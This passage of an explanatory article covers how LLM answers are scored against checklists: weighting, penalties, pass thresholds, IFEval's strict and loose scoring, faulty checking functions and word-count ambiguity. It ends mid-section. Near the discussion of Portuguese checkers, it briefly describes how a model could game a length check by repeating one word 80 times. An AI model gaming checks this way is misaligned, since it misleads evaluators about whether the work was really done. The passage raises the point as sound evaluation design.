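If the peanut requirement is worth 10 points and the other six are worth 5 each, a recipe that fails only the peanut requirement still scores 30/40 = 0.75, even though the meal could kill someone. A safe recipe that lacks only the side dish and the shopping list gets the same score. The dangerous recipe would score below 0.50 only if the peanut requirement were worth more than the other six together.

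Real checklists have this problem too. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 checklists that people had written for professional and technical tasks. In the worst case, where an answer failed only the essential criterion with the smallest weight, it could still keep 95% of the score on average. In 10 of the 48 checklists for which they could compare weight with importance, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. However, a panel of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5 judged which criteria were essential, so some of these mismatches may be the panel's mistakes.

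A model can also set the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare the criteria for a prompt two at a time and say which was more important. They asked about each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first option, and calculated the weights from the results. They then measured how often the better answer in a pair got the higher score, using six datasets in which the better answer was already known. Accuracy was 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points higher than with equal weights. The largest gain, from 72.0% to 76.2%, was on a dataset about following precise instructions. Asking GPT-4.1 for all the weights at once barely helped, and slightly lowered accuracy on two datasets. Yang and colleagues adjusted two settings separately for each dataset, so the gains may be smaller on new prompts.

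Better weights don't solve the peanut problem, because a sum always lets some points make up for others. CFBench has a third score that avoids this by dividing requirements into primary and secondary ones. An answer that fails any primary requirement gets 0. For the rest, Zhang and colleagues calculate

0.5 + 0.5 × share of secondary requirements met

and count the answer as satisfactory if the result is above 0.8. They chose this threshold on the basis of user feedback. In practice, an answer has to meet all the primary requirements and more than 60% of the secondary ones. If the peanut requirement is primary, the dangerous recipe gets 0. The safe recipe without a side dish or shopping list meets four of six secondary requirements, for a result of 0.83, and passes. GPT-4o's answers were satisfactory by this standard for 73.5% of all CFBench prompts, whereas 65.3% passed every check.

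Other benchmarks deduct points for things an answer should not contain. *PRBench* (2025), which tests legal and financial reasoning, takes this approach from HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, uses a formula of the same kind:

score = (points earned − penalties) / all positive points

The score depends on how the checks are worded. Suppose the auditor replaces the 10-point check for a peanut-free recipe with a 10-point penalty for including peanuts. The dangerous recipe now scores (30 − 10)/30 = 0.67 instead of 0.75, because the penalty isn't part of the denominator. *PRBench* offers a normalized score that reduces this effect by accounting for the lowest total a checklist allows. If the lowest possible total (−10) becomes 0 and the highest (30) becomes 1, the recipe again scores (20 + 10)/(30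 + 10) = 0.75.

Penalties can also push a score below zero. *Beyond Fluency* deliberately allows this, on the grounds that an answer that is wrong and adds fabrications is misleading, not just unhelpful. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) limits its scores to between 0 and 100 but treats errors as worse than omissions. For three of its dimensions, an answer earns full credit for meeting a criterion, half credit for partly meeting it, nothing for an omission and minus half for an error.

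This is reasonable for medical advice, since a false statement about a treatment can do more harm than silence. It works less well for the hotel answer, which would lose half a point for the overlong review but would simply earn no points for the missing summary. Most people who had asked for that text would be more annoyed about the summary. Penalties for errors are better suited to facts that somebody may act on than to rules about layout and length.

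Subtracting a penalty from the total has the same weakness as weighting a criterion, because an answer can earn the points back elsewhere. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how to train models with checklists, addresses this with *failure clauses*. Each names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all the credit in one group of criteria. Credit from other groups can still make up for the loss.

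### Which score for which purpose?

To find out what is wrong with a model, it is best to keep the individual verdicts. Over many prompts, it is useful to calculate a separate pass rate for each type of requirement. Wen and colleagues used this kind of breakdown and found that models had more trouble with format and prescribed words than with topic and style.

The average per-answer rate is a sensible way to compare models if each prompt stands for one user's request, because longer requests then don't count more than shorter ones. It also helps to report the all-pass rate, because the two scores are informative at different levels of ability. On the easier half of CFBench, the five best models had averages between 0.943 and 0.960, while their all-pass rates ranged more widely, from 0.836 to 0.874. The all-pass rate can be too strict for weak models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct passed every check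 on only 12.2% of the harder prompts, although its average was 0.562. With either score, the auditor needs to apply the same checks to every model, because dropping checks based on what an answer left out gives each model a different denominator.

An average over many answers doesn't help decide whether to accept a single one, because a good answer to one prompt can't make up for a bad answer to another. An answer should pass every check if all the requirements are firm, but a threshold can work if some are optional. *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into automated tests, accepts an answer if its weighted score reaches a set level. A threshold of 0.75 would accept the peanut recipe, while 0.80 would reject both that recipe and the safe one that has no side dish or shopping list. A requirement that nobody can waive therefore needs its own condition, as in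 CFBench's priority score.

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses thresholds to judge whether AI agents can complete professional projects, such as financial due diligence. A subtask needs 90 points out of 100 to pass. The best of seven systems, which ran on Claude Opus 5, passed only half of the 150 subtasks. For a client who has to use each piece of work, this pass rate is more informative than an average score.

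All these formulas take the verdicts as correct, although researchers can adjust an average if they know how often the judge is wrong.

### Scores over close variants of a prompt

A model may also pass every check on a prompt partly by luck. Wen and colleagues tested for this in prompts with branches by grouping prompts that were identical except for the condition, such as one about the Mona Lisa and one about a painting of a galloping horse. They gave credit only if the model passed every check on every prompt in the group. A model that always takes the first branch would get some single prompts right but could not pass a whole group. GPT-4 passed only 14.9% of the groups with choices nested inside other choices.

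Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, apply the same idea to small changes of many kinds. Their score, reliable@k, counts a prompt as solved only if the model also succeeds on close variants of it:

reliable@k = 1 if the answers to all k versions pass, otherwise 0

A model's overall result is the share of cases that score 1. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy on the original prompts.

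Dong and colleagues built their benchmark, IFEval++, from IFEval, an older set of 541 prompts with requirements that code can check. They expanded each prompt into a case of ten, made up of the original and nine variants. Three variants reword the original, three add a compatible requirement, and three change a detail such as a number. For example, one original asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Its variants include a reworded version, one that asks for around 450 words, and one that also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The added requirement is only a distraction and doesn't affect the verdict. To pass, an answer must meet all the other requirements under IFEval's strict scoring rather than its loose scoring.

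GPT-5 had the best result of the 46 models. It passed 95.9% of the original prompts but passed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases, a relative drop of 18.3%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, dropped by 61.8%. The ranking also changed, with Gemma-3-IT-27B rising from 17th among the open models on the original prompts to 7th on reliable@10.

Much of the drop is expected when a model must succeed ten times in a row. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance on each version and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual result is better because its failures cluster in the same cases. The drop alone therefore doesn't prove that GPT-5 is sensitive to small changes in a prompt.

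A second experiment is better evidence. Dong and colleagues gave four models each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the answers. Llama-3.3-70B passed 92.1% of the prompts in the main test and passed all ten repetitions for 85.6% of them, but it passed all ten versions in only 71.0% of cases. The variants must therefore have caused failures that randomness does not explain. However, some variants are harder than the original because they add or change a requirement. Rewording had a smaller effect than adding a requirement. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of cases, and the original and all three versions with an added requirement in 86.5%.

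This kind of score also needs very clean test data, because one impossible variant among the ten makes every model fail the whole case. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to screen the variants, after a trial in which it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts.

The idea for the benchmark came from a pilot experiment that varied only the length requirement. Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts with a word limit into templates, then filled in "at least", "at most" or "around" and every multiple of ten from 50 to 800. This made 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts for Qwen3-8B. The pass rate varied sharply with the number of words requested, and "around" was the hardest of the three wordings. The larger Qwen3-32B was unstable in the same way.

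Even changing a limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many answers fail. The second limit is looser, so the extra failures can't come from a harder requirement. A benchmark that tests each prompt with a single number could therefore give a noticeably different score if its author had chosen a different number.

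## Can a program check formatting rules?

IFEval, the benchmark that Dong and colleagues expanded, set the pattern for checking formatting rules with code. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google built it to test answers without human graders or a judge (*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023). It covers 25 types of requirement that a simple program can test, from a title in double angle brackets to a ban on commas. It leaves out requests such as "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard. Each type has a small function that takes the answer and any settings from the prompt, such as the number of bullet points, and returns true or false.

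Zhou and colleagues built the 541 prompts from simple tasks, such as writing an essay, by adding one to three requirements at random. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, the documentation for a version of the benchmark in a UK government repository, gives an example. The user asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted section titles. One function counts the words, another looks for commas and a third counts the highlights. None of them tests whether the text is a summary or is about Raymond.

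### How the functions work

Many of the 25 types involve Markdown, a way of formatting plain text with punctuation marks. An asterisk at the start of a line makes a bullet point, double asterisks around a phrase make it bold, and a number sign (#) makes a heading. Chatbots often write in Markdown, and the user's screen shows the formatted result.

The function for bullet points counts the lines that begin with a bullet mark and compares the total with the number in the prompt. Google Research's *instructions test* (2024), a file of test cases for IFEval's functions, shows which lines count. A line can begin with an asterisk or a hyphen, with or without a space after it. An asterisk in the middle of a sentence doesn't count, and neither does a row of three asterisks between paragraphs. Markdown, by contrast, requires a space after the mark, so the function counts a line that begins "*Breakfast"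 as a bullet point, but Markdown displays it as ordinary text with an asterisk. Markdown also allows a plus sign as a bullet mark, which the test cases don't cover.

A fixed closing phrase is simpler to check. In one prompt, the model must write a poem about two people who meet in a coffee shop and end its answer with the exact phrase "Is there anything else I can help with?" The function compares the end of the answer with this phrase, so the answer fails if the model adds "Enjoy!" afterwards.

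JSON is a text format for exchanging data between programs that gives each piece of data a name, as in {"customer": 6, "review": "The air conditioning rattled until morning."}. To check whether an answer is valid JSON, a program can pass it to a parser, which either reads the data or reports an error. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) uses this method in a newer benchmark. The benchmark's function first removes any code fence, the lines of three backticks that models often put around code. The answer passes if the parser then reports no error.

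This tests less than a user may want, because the parser checks only the syntax. Suppose the hotel prompt had asked for JSON with the fields "customer" and "review", and the model had named the second field "comment". The answer would pass, but software that looked for "review" would find nothing. Even the number 42 on its own is valid JSON. If a prompt names particular fields, the auditor needs another check for those fields and the type of value in each, which a program can also do.

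### Strict and loose scoring

Exact rules can reject answers that most people would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may write "P.S. \*\*I do like the cake\*\*", where the double asterisks make the sentence bold. The reader sees the right words, but the asterisks keep the text from matching the required phrase, so a simple comparison produces a false fail.

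IFEval therefore has two kinds of scoring. Strict scoring tests the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also tests edited copies, and the answer passes if any version meets the requirement. There are three possible edits:

- delete the asterisks
- drop the first line, which may be an introduction such as "Sure, here it is:"
- drop the last line, which may be a courtesy such as "Hope it helps."

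Each of the three edits can be applied or left out, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. Deleting the asterisks corrects the false fail in the email.

The same edits can create false passes. Zhou and colleagues warn that an answer that breaks a word limit may pass once its first line is removed. For example, if the limit is 100 words and an answer has 107, with 12 in the first line, the copy without that line has 95 and passes. The code can't determine whether the line it removes is a throwaway introduction or the main point. Similarly, an answer with five bullet points passes a check for exactly four if the fifth is on the last line.

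Google Research's (2024) scoring code also tests each requirement separately, so two requirements can pass on different versions of the same answer. Suppose the prompt with the 100-word limit also requires the word "harbour", which appears only in the first line. The original passes the check for the word, and the shortened copy passes the check for length. Loose scoring then counts the answer as fully correct, although no version meets both requirements. A comment in the code rightly describes loose scoring as an upper bound. Both kinds of scoring fail an empty answer, which would otherwise pass every ban on commas or particular words.

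In 2023, GPT-4 passed every check on 76.9% of the prompts with strict scoring and 79.3% with loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google, scored 43.1% and 47.0%. Inspect Evals reports a "final accuracy" that averages the all-pass rate and the item-level pass rate under both strict and loose scoring. This would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3%, which is neither the share of prompts nor the share of individual checks it passed, and can't be compared with a strict score reported elsewhere.

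The choice between strict and loose can also reverse a ranking. Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues (2026), in *CAPITU*, use both for a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, in which every prompt concerns a classic of Brazilian literature. Sabiazinho-4, a model that specialises in Portuguese, had an all-pass rate of 87.0% with either method. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 86.0% with strict scoring and 93.0% with loose scoring, so it was either slightly behind or clearly ahead. (Most of the benchmark's creators work for Maritaca AI, the company that makes Sabiazinho-4.)

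Claude Haiku 4.5 had an even larger gap, scoring 73.5% on the strict check and 84.0% on the loose one. One reason was that it often started with a heading, which in 13 cases broke a requirement to begin the answer with a particular word. One prompt required "Observando" ("observing") as the first word, and the model began with the heading "# Observando 'A Hora da Estrela' como Espelho Social". The program took the number sign as the first word and failed the answer. Bonás and colleagues regard this as the model's mistake, and they are right if the requirement is read literally. But the number sign disappears when Markdown is rendered, so a reader would see "Observando" first.

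The better verdict depends on how the answer will be used. A person won't mind "Here is your data:" above a block of JSON, but a program that expects only JSON will stop with an error. Loose scoring would pass the answer despite that line, even though the prompt asked for the entire output in JSON.

### Prompts and functions that disagree

IFEval's prompts were filtered with a language model and reviewed by hand, but many faults remained. Dong and colleagues manually reviewed the prompts again, collected reports from other users, and listed 49 of the 541 prompts (9%) as needing revision.

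| Fault | Example | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The function also requires English | The prompt asks for capital letters only and doesn't mention a language | 29 |
| Two requirements exclude each other | Repeat this request (which contains commas) word for word, and use no commas | 6 |
| The function tests the opposite of the prompt | The prompt wants the letter "o" at least 6 times, but the function wants it fewer than 6 times | 5 |
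| The function requires two different texts | The prompt asks only for "two jokes" | 4 |
| The language rule is too strict | Tell a joke only in Swahili, but include "thursday" and "amalgamation" | 3 |
| The function requires an exact number | The prompt asks for at least 5 sections, but the function wants exactly 5 | 1 |
| The prompt has a typing error | It asks for 6 asterisks and shows 7 | 1 |

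The most common fault is probably the least serious, because a model will normally answer an English prompt in English. But it means that the function for capital letters tests for both capitals and English. GPT-5 passed this check only 80.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the check on titles. Dong and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognising which pieces of text contain lowercase letters. Another possibility is that the program sometimes misidentifies the language of a text in capitals, and the results would count this as a failure to use capitals.

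The reversed prompts are worse, because a correct answer fails and an incorrect one passes. If all five are like the example, these and the six impossible prompts make up 2% of the benchmark, so even a perfect model could not score much above 98% with strict scoring. Loose scoring can accidentally pass answers to the impossible prompts. If a model repeats the request on the first line and avoids commas after that, the full answer passes the check for repetition, and the copy without the first line passes the ban on commas. A sensible person would probably interpret the request the same way.

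In another case, the prompt was fine but the function could not test it. The prompt asked for a tweet with at least four hashtags, which IFEval tested by counting the character "#". But its counting function accepted only the letters a to z, so Dong and colleagues changed it to accept any character.

They repaired the reversed prompts by rewriting them to match the functions. This is fine for a benchmark, where researchers choose the wording of the prompts. An auditor can't rewrite a real user's request and has to correct the function instead.

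### Requirements that no answer can meet

Some prompts contain requirements that conflict. The request for an interview about Fermat's Last Theorem required the answer to cover various aspects as frequently asked questions, in at most three sentences. Two questions and two answers already make four sentences. Recording only a failure would count the user's mistake against the model.

Anand and Chattaraj tried to separate the two. They combined 22 program-checked requirements at random, from one to twenty per prompt, and left impossible combinations in because nobody screens real prompts for them. They also tested all 231 pairs and identified 15 as logically impossible, such as a maximum of 50 words with a minimum of 150. Nine of the 15 involve JSON. For example, an answer that consists only of valid JSON can't also have a Markdown heading.

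For the other 216 pairs, they compared how often a model met both requirements with how often it met each one alone:

interaction = share of answers that meet both − (share that meet A alone × share that meet B alone)

An interaction near 0 means that the requirements don't affect each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points when that was the only requirement, and always included a section on assumptions when that was the only one. It never met both requirements together, so the interaction was 0 − (1 × 1) = −1. For this model, 26 of the 216 pairs of requirements (12%) conflicted. The exact rate is doubtful because Anand and Chattaraj report a confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, which excludes their own estimate.

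They describe these conflicts as cases where the model could have met both requirements but didn't. That is literally true, but some verdicts may still be unfair. In one of the 26 pairs, the section on assumptions must have at least two items. If a model writes five bullet points of advice and then two of assumptions, the function counts seven. The model could have kept to five in total, but many users would have wanted five pieces of advice. In another pair, the answer must be JSON and have a title of no more than ten words. The function treats the first line as the title, so it fails JSON written on one long line. It might pass the same data if the first line held only an opening bracket, although neither version has a title.

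With twenty requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 60% of them on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Impossible pairs explain only part of the shortfall. Four of the 15 impossible pairs have no requirements in common with each other. A prompt with twenty of the 22 requirements leaves out only two, so it still contains at least two of these four pairs. An answer must fail at least one requirement in each, so it can meet at most 18. The highest possible score is therefore 90% or a little less, far above what any of the three models achieved.

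Careful planning doesn't prevent every contradiction. Bonás and colleagues checked by hand which types of requirement could go together, but a program then filled in the details at random. One prompt required an acrostic in which the first letters of the lines spell CÉU ("sky"), and also exactly eight lines, although the word has only three letters. Claude Haiku 4.5 started spelling the word again on the fourth line of the acrostic, and it is hard to say what would have been better. The program failed the answer for a different reason, the heading at the top.

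When two requirements in a prompt contradict each other, it makes sense to report the contradiction separately from the verdicts on the answer. The auditor can record which requirement the answer met and note that no answer could meet both. Marking the answer wrong would be misleading, because no better one was possible.

### How accurate are newer checkers?

Bonás and colleagues checked 100 of their functions' verdicts, 53 passes and 47 fails, on answers from six models. A person judged whether each answer met the requirement, without seeing the program's verdict, and agreed with the program in 92 cases. The other eight were all false fails, where the program had failed an answer that the person considered correct. That is about one in six of the 47 fails.

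In five of the eight errors, the prompt asked for a bulleted list without saying how long it should be, but the function required a minimum number of items. Two errors involved the Portuguese word "nos", which the program counted as a first-person pronoun, although in these sentences it was a contraction meaning "in the". In the last case, the answer had enough connecting words, but some of them weren't on the program's list.

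Bonás and colleagues conclude that their published scores are lower bounds, and that fixing these errors would raise most models' strict scores by one or two percentage points. The estimate is plausible, but the evidence for a lower bound is weaker than it appears. If 5% of the program's passes were wrong, a random sample of 53 passes would still contain no false ones about 7% of the time. One person also made all the decisions, and some, such as what counts as a connecting word, are debatable.

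Anand and Chattaraj made their functions more lenient from the start. They accept headings in capitals or lowercase and any kind of list mark, a policy that came out of a pilot audit that changed 8% of the verdicts. They then compared 19 of the functions with human labels, and 18 matched exactly. The exception was the check for at least two named sources, which wrongly failed three of 15 answers. (It is also the one furthest from a pure formatting rule.)

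The perfect match came only after a repair to the function for short titles. It had passed answers whose first line was just a code fence, because it treated the fence as a title. The researchers found these false passes only by comparing verdicts with human labels. The samples were small, at 15 to 31 answers per function. A function that is wrong 10% of the time would still match all the labels in a sample of 15 about one time in five. The researchers only spot-checked another three functions.

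### Why most errors are false fails

A function that checks formatting usually looks for a pattern, but there are often several valid ways to write what the user wants. The programmer lists the forms that come to mind, and the function rejects other valid forms. An answer that ignores the requirement rarely matches the pattern by chance. For example, an answer that omits a requested postscript is unlikely to contain "P.S." elsewhere.

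Developers can add more forms as they find them. IFEval's postscript function once required the postscript to start on a new line, but Google Research dropped this rule, according to a comment in the test file. The function also accepts "P. S." with a space in the middle. Each such change removes some false fails but makes the function less exact. Another function checks whether the model gave one of several set answers, such as "My answer is no." It passes an answer that adds two more sentences about being a chatbot, although the instruction in the IFEval prompt is to choose just one phrase.

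If the program's list of connecting words is incomplete, it fails some answers that contain enough of them. When a requirement forbids certain words instead, an incomplete list makes the program pass answers that contain forbidden words missing from its list. Bonás and colleagues therefore left out requirements such as "avoid clichés", since nobody can list every cliché.

A function can also pass a wrong answer when it tests only part of a requirement, such as accepting JSON that has the wrong fields. Bonás and colleagues point out that a model could repeat the word "resumo" ("summary") 80 times and pass the length check on an 80-word summary. They added an optional coherence score, assigned by a judge, that counts for a third of the total. With full marks for following instructions and none for coherence, the 80 repetitions would score 0.67.

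None of the audited answers exploited a gap like this. But they were ordinary answers from models that weren't being rewarded for exploiting gaps, so the audits provide little evidence of how the same functions would perform if developers used them to train a model.

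## Why are word counts and other numeric limits hard to check?

Word limits are hard to check because someone first has to decide what a word is (the unit), which parts of the answer count (the scope) and how far the answer may be from the target (the tolerance). Without these decisions, "500 words" is not an exact number, and two programs without bugs can give opposite results for the same answer.

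### What is a word, and what is a sentence?

Four simple rules give these results for the sentence "State-of-the-art models scored 94.5% in Table 2."

| Rule | What the program finds | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Split at spaces | State-of-the-art / models / scored / 94.5% / in / Table / 2. | 7 words |
| Find unbroken runs of letters and digits (the pattern `\w+`) | State / of / the / art / models / scored / 94 / 5 / in / Table / 2 | 11 words |
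| Split at every full stop | State-of-the-art models scored 94 / 5% in Table 2 | 2 sentences |
| Split at full stops followed by a space | The whole sentence | 1 sentence |

With a limit of ten words, the sentence passes under the first rule and fails under the second. A person who counts "state of the art" as four words but "94.5%" as one would get exactly ten. The third rule puts a sentence break inside a decimal number. Requiring a space after the full stop fixes that, but it splits "Dr. Lee arrived." into two sentences.

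Sample code from a programming course at Whitman College counts words by splitting text at spaces, tabs and line breaks. An exercise in the same file treats every period, question mark and exclamation point as the end of a sentence. Splitting at spaces turns any mark that stands alone into a word, so the Markdown heading "# Breakfast" counts as two words, although the reader sees only one.

The choice of counting rule doesn't matter if the answer is far from the limit. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and allows fewer than 487 words, and the answer has 11 words.

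Many answers come close to an exact number set by the prompt without hitting it. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models answer short questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, counting words by splitting at spaces. With the plainest wording, the 11 models in their main analysis hit the number 49.5% of the time. The average error over all answers was 0.71 words, so the answers that missed were off by only about 1.4 words on average. A different rule for counting hyphenated words or headings could reverse many of these pass-or-fail verdicts.

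Counting words by splitting text at spaces doesn't work for languages that don't put spaces between words. According to the documentation for textmetrics, a library for the Gleam programming language, Chinese, Japanese or Korean text without spaces counts as one word. A Chinese essay of any length would therefore meet almost any maximum word limit and fail almost any minimum.

A character limit suits Chinese better than a word limit, but "character" needs a definition too. The textmetrics library counts characters as a reader sees them, so "naïve" always has five. A program that counts stored codes may count six, because a computer can store "ï" as an "i" followed by a separate code for the dots.

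### Which parts of the answer count?

The hotel answer has 130 words with the labels CUSTOMER 1 to CUSTOMER 10 and 110 without them. If the prompt had set a maximum of 120 words, the answer would pass only if the checker left out the labels.

A word count depends on whether titles and citations are included. Suppose an answer to the Inspect Evals prompt about Raymond III has 295 words of prose and three two-word titles. It reaches the required 300 words only if the titles count. In an essay, a program that splits text at spaces counts a citation such as "(Smith et al., 2020)" as four words, so twenty such citations add 80.

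Benchmarks differ in which text they count. Zhan and colleagues count everything the user can see, including headings and introductory remarks. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) combines up to 12 code-checked requirements in one prompt and counts only the text between two tags that mark the final answer. If a model began with "Here is your answer:" outside the tags, the line would add four words to the count in the first benchmark and none in the second.

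However, some models often left out the tags. Gemini 3.1 Pro used them in only 47% of its answers. For the rest, the program had to count the whole output, including any reasoning it contained.

An audit of an earlier version of the benchmark, which lacked the tags, shows why Vasileva needed them. Models often wrote an answer that met a requirement and then added a note that broke it. For example, a model wrote an essay without the letter "j", then added a note saying so, which contained a "j". Such notes accounted for 3,721 disputed failures. In 708 of these, the word count had to be divisible by a given number, so even one extra word could change the verdict.

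### How close is close enough?

Whether a 460-word answer satisfies a prompt that asks for "around 500 words" depends on the margin the checker allows. Zhou and colleagues list "around" among IFEval's word limits, along with "at least" and "at most", but give no margin for it. The benchmark's code may not test "around" at all, since the description in systems-analysis.ru's *IFEval Benchmark* gives only minimums and maximums for the number of sentences. Any pass rate for "around", including the one in Dong and colleagues' pilot experiment, depends on the margin used.

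Even a firm limit can be ambiguous by one. "At most 3 sentences" allows three and "less than 3" does not, but people don't always use these phrases carefully. One prompt in a copy of the IFEval data on Hugging Face avoids the problem by adding "just 1 sentence or 2 sentences" in brackets.

Later benchmarks use several kinds of tolerance. Zhan and colleagues test both exact numbers and an inclusive range of 8 to 12 words. Baxi (2025), in *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*, asked for explanations of exactly 35 words and had judges grade them from 0 to 10. An exact match earned 10, an error of up to three words earned 8 or 9, and an error of four to seven words earned 6 or 7.

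Vasileva records both a verdict and a partial score. If the target is exactly 50 words, an answer with 48 fails but gets a partial score of about 0.96. This helps distinguish a near miss from an answer that is far off, but partial scores make models look much better at following instructions than they are. Across all 36 types of requirement in the benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B had an average partial score of 74.6% but passed only 46.4% of the checks.

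If a prompt asks for "exactly 50" words, a 48-word answer is wrong. If it asks for "around 50", the auditor has to choose a margin, preferably before reading any answers, because a margin chosen afterwards can favor one model, even if nobody intends it to.

### False sentences in lists and code

For the audit of the earlier version, Vasileva re-examined 55,962 failed checks and disputed 5,733 of the verdicts (10.2%). The notes at the end of answers were the most common cause, but the program that split text into sentences also made mistakes. It ended a sentence at any period, question mark or exclamation point followed by a space, so it counted "1. First item. 2. Second item." as four sentences, including "1." and "2."

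Numbered lists caused 379 of the disputed verdicts. In 39 of these, the prompt had asked for an exact number of sentences. In many of the others, the prompt had asked for sentences in alphabetical order, and the program treated the list numbers as the first words of the sentences.

Code blocks caused another 503 cases. One answer had five sentences of prose and a block of code, but the program counted eight sentences because it also split the code at its periods. Of these cases, 52 concerned the number of sentences, 95 the number of paragraphs, and 92 whether the word count was divisible by a given number.

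One extra sentence break can make an answer fail several checks. For example, if a prompt asks for exactly five sentences whose first letters spell DREAM, an extra break spoils both the count and the spelling. In the final benchmark, failures on these two types of requirement had a correlation of 0.50, which Vasileva attributes to their shared dependence on the number of sentences. Both checks can fail because the model writes the wrong number of sentences or because the checking program miscounts them.

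Vasileva also reports that a second implementation of the checks agreed with the first on 99.98% of 25,000 verdicts, differing on about five. This is good evidence that the code implements its rules correctly, but not that the rules match what a reader would call a sentence, because two programs that both split after "1." will give the same wrong count. The comparison also excluded the verdicts that the audit had disputed, so the figure does not measure the accuracy of the whole benchmark.

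A later audit of the expanded benchmark found more mistakes of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 examined samples of answers that had narrowly failed, and Vasileva checked by hand every verdict it flagged as possibly wrong. The program had treated JSON, tables and bullet lists as prose. Among near misses on sentence order, between 33% and 59% of the failures were false. These rates come from small samples of borderline cases, so they don't apply to all failures.

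Vasileva then changed the code to remove such material before splitting the text, and rescored the answers. The list of six repaired checks does not include the one for an exact number of sentences.

Counting can also produce false passes. When a prompt asked for an exact number of code blocks, 82.4% of the answers that passed used empty blocks, which few users would have wanted.

### Can a judge count?

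A judge may miscount sentences even if it recognizes that "1." is not a sentence. Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "State-of-the-art" may take several tokens and "models" only one, so the number of tokens doesn't give the number of words. A judge that answers immediately has to estimate the total, which may be enough to tell 50 words from 500, but not 498 from 502. The judge can instead number the words one by one, but a single mistake makes the total wrong.

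Models make such mistakes even when they count carefully. In one of Vasileva's examples, Claude 4.7 Opus had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. It drafted them, counted the words and corrected several errors. The final counts were 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9, so two of the three pairs still differed by one word. A judge has an easier task, because the text doesn't change while the judge counts.

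Baxi used three judges to check the 35-word limit and reports almost perfect agreement (kappa = 0.90). But the calculation only distinguished scores above 0.7 from those below it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The high agreement therefore means that the judges could tell answers near 35 words from those further away, not that they counted correctly.

A program could have counted the words, and Baxi's inconsistent results suggest that this would have been worthwhile. For medium-length prompts, the paper gives an average compliance score of 6.54 out of 10 in one place, but in another no model averages more than 0.29 out of 1.

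A judge can also write code. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to write and run Python programs while they compare two answers. In one example, the judge's program counts 58 uses of the letter "O" in one answer and 60 in the other. The paper argues that tools let judges avoid errors they would make with text alone.

The counts are exact, but the judge still has to choose what to count. Its program counts only capital letters, as noted in a code comment, and another judge might reasonably include lowercase ones. One example is also too few to tell how often a judge writes the right program. A judge that writes new code for every answer may apply different rules to two answers to the same prompt.

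Fixed code avoids this inconsistency. Learning Commons' sentence structure evaluator first counts words and sentences with a standard Python library, then gives the totals to a language model. The model uses them to work out figures that require some understanding of grammar, such as the number of subordinate clauses.

### Does an exact count help a model correct its answer?

If a draft has 112 words and the limit is 100, a program can instruct the model to delete 12. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such feedback works with 19 models. In 480 of its tasks, a model had to write an exact number of words and include certain words or phrases. After each draft, a program reported the current length, the target, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times. The same program judged the final answer,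 so its feedback was always correct by the test's standard.

Success rates on these tasks ranged from 1.5% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%, but Qwen3.7 Plus reached only 43.0%. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 79.4% of cases and the much larger Qwen3 32B in 30.0%.

When Jiang and colleagues gave two models the same drafts by GLM-4 9B, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 85.4% of them and GLM-4 9B corrected only 8.3%, so better first drafts don't explain the difference in correction rates.

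To see how models used the feedback, the researchers gave them the same draft with different target word counts. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged, whether the program's feedback was to delete ten words or add twenty. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words but added too few.

Many models also kept repeating their own drafts. In 84.8% of the 5,272 failed attempts at an exact length, the model repeated an earlier draft word for word. More than half of the failed attempts ended with three identical drafts in a row.

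Jiang and colleagues tried to stop two of the models from repeating themselves by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the conversation, leaving only the current draft and its word count. This raised the chance that the model would write something new in the next round by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points. If a model starts to repeat itself, trying another model may therefore be better than allowing more revisions.

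The quality of the counting rule matters more for the strongest models. If the program counts code or titles that the user meant to exclude, a model that follows the feedback perfectly will write an answer of the wrong length.

### How to write a limit that two checkers decide alike

A clear limit states the unit, the scope and the tolerance. Instead of "Write around 500 words," a prompt could say:

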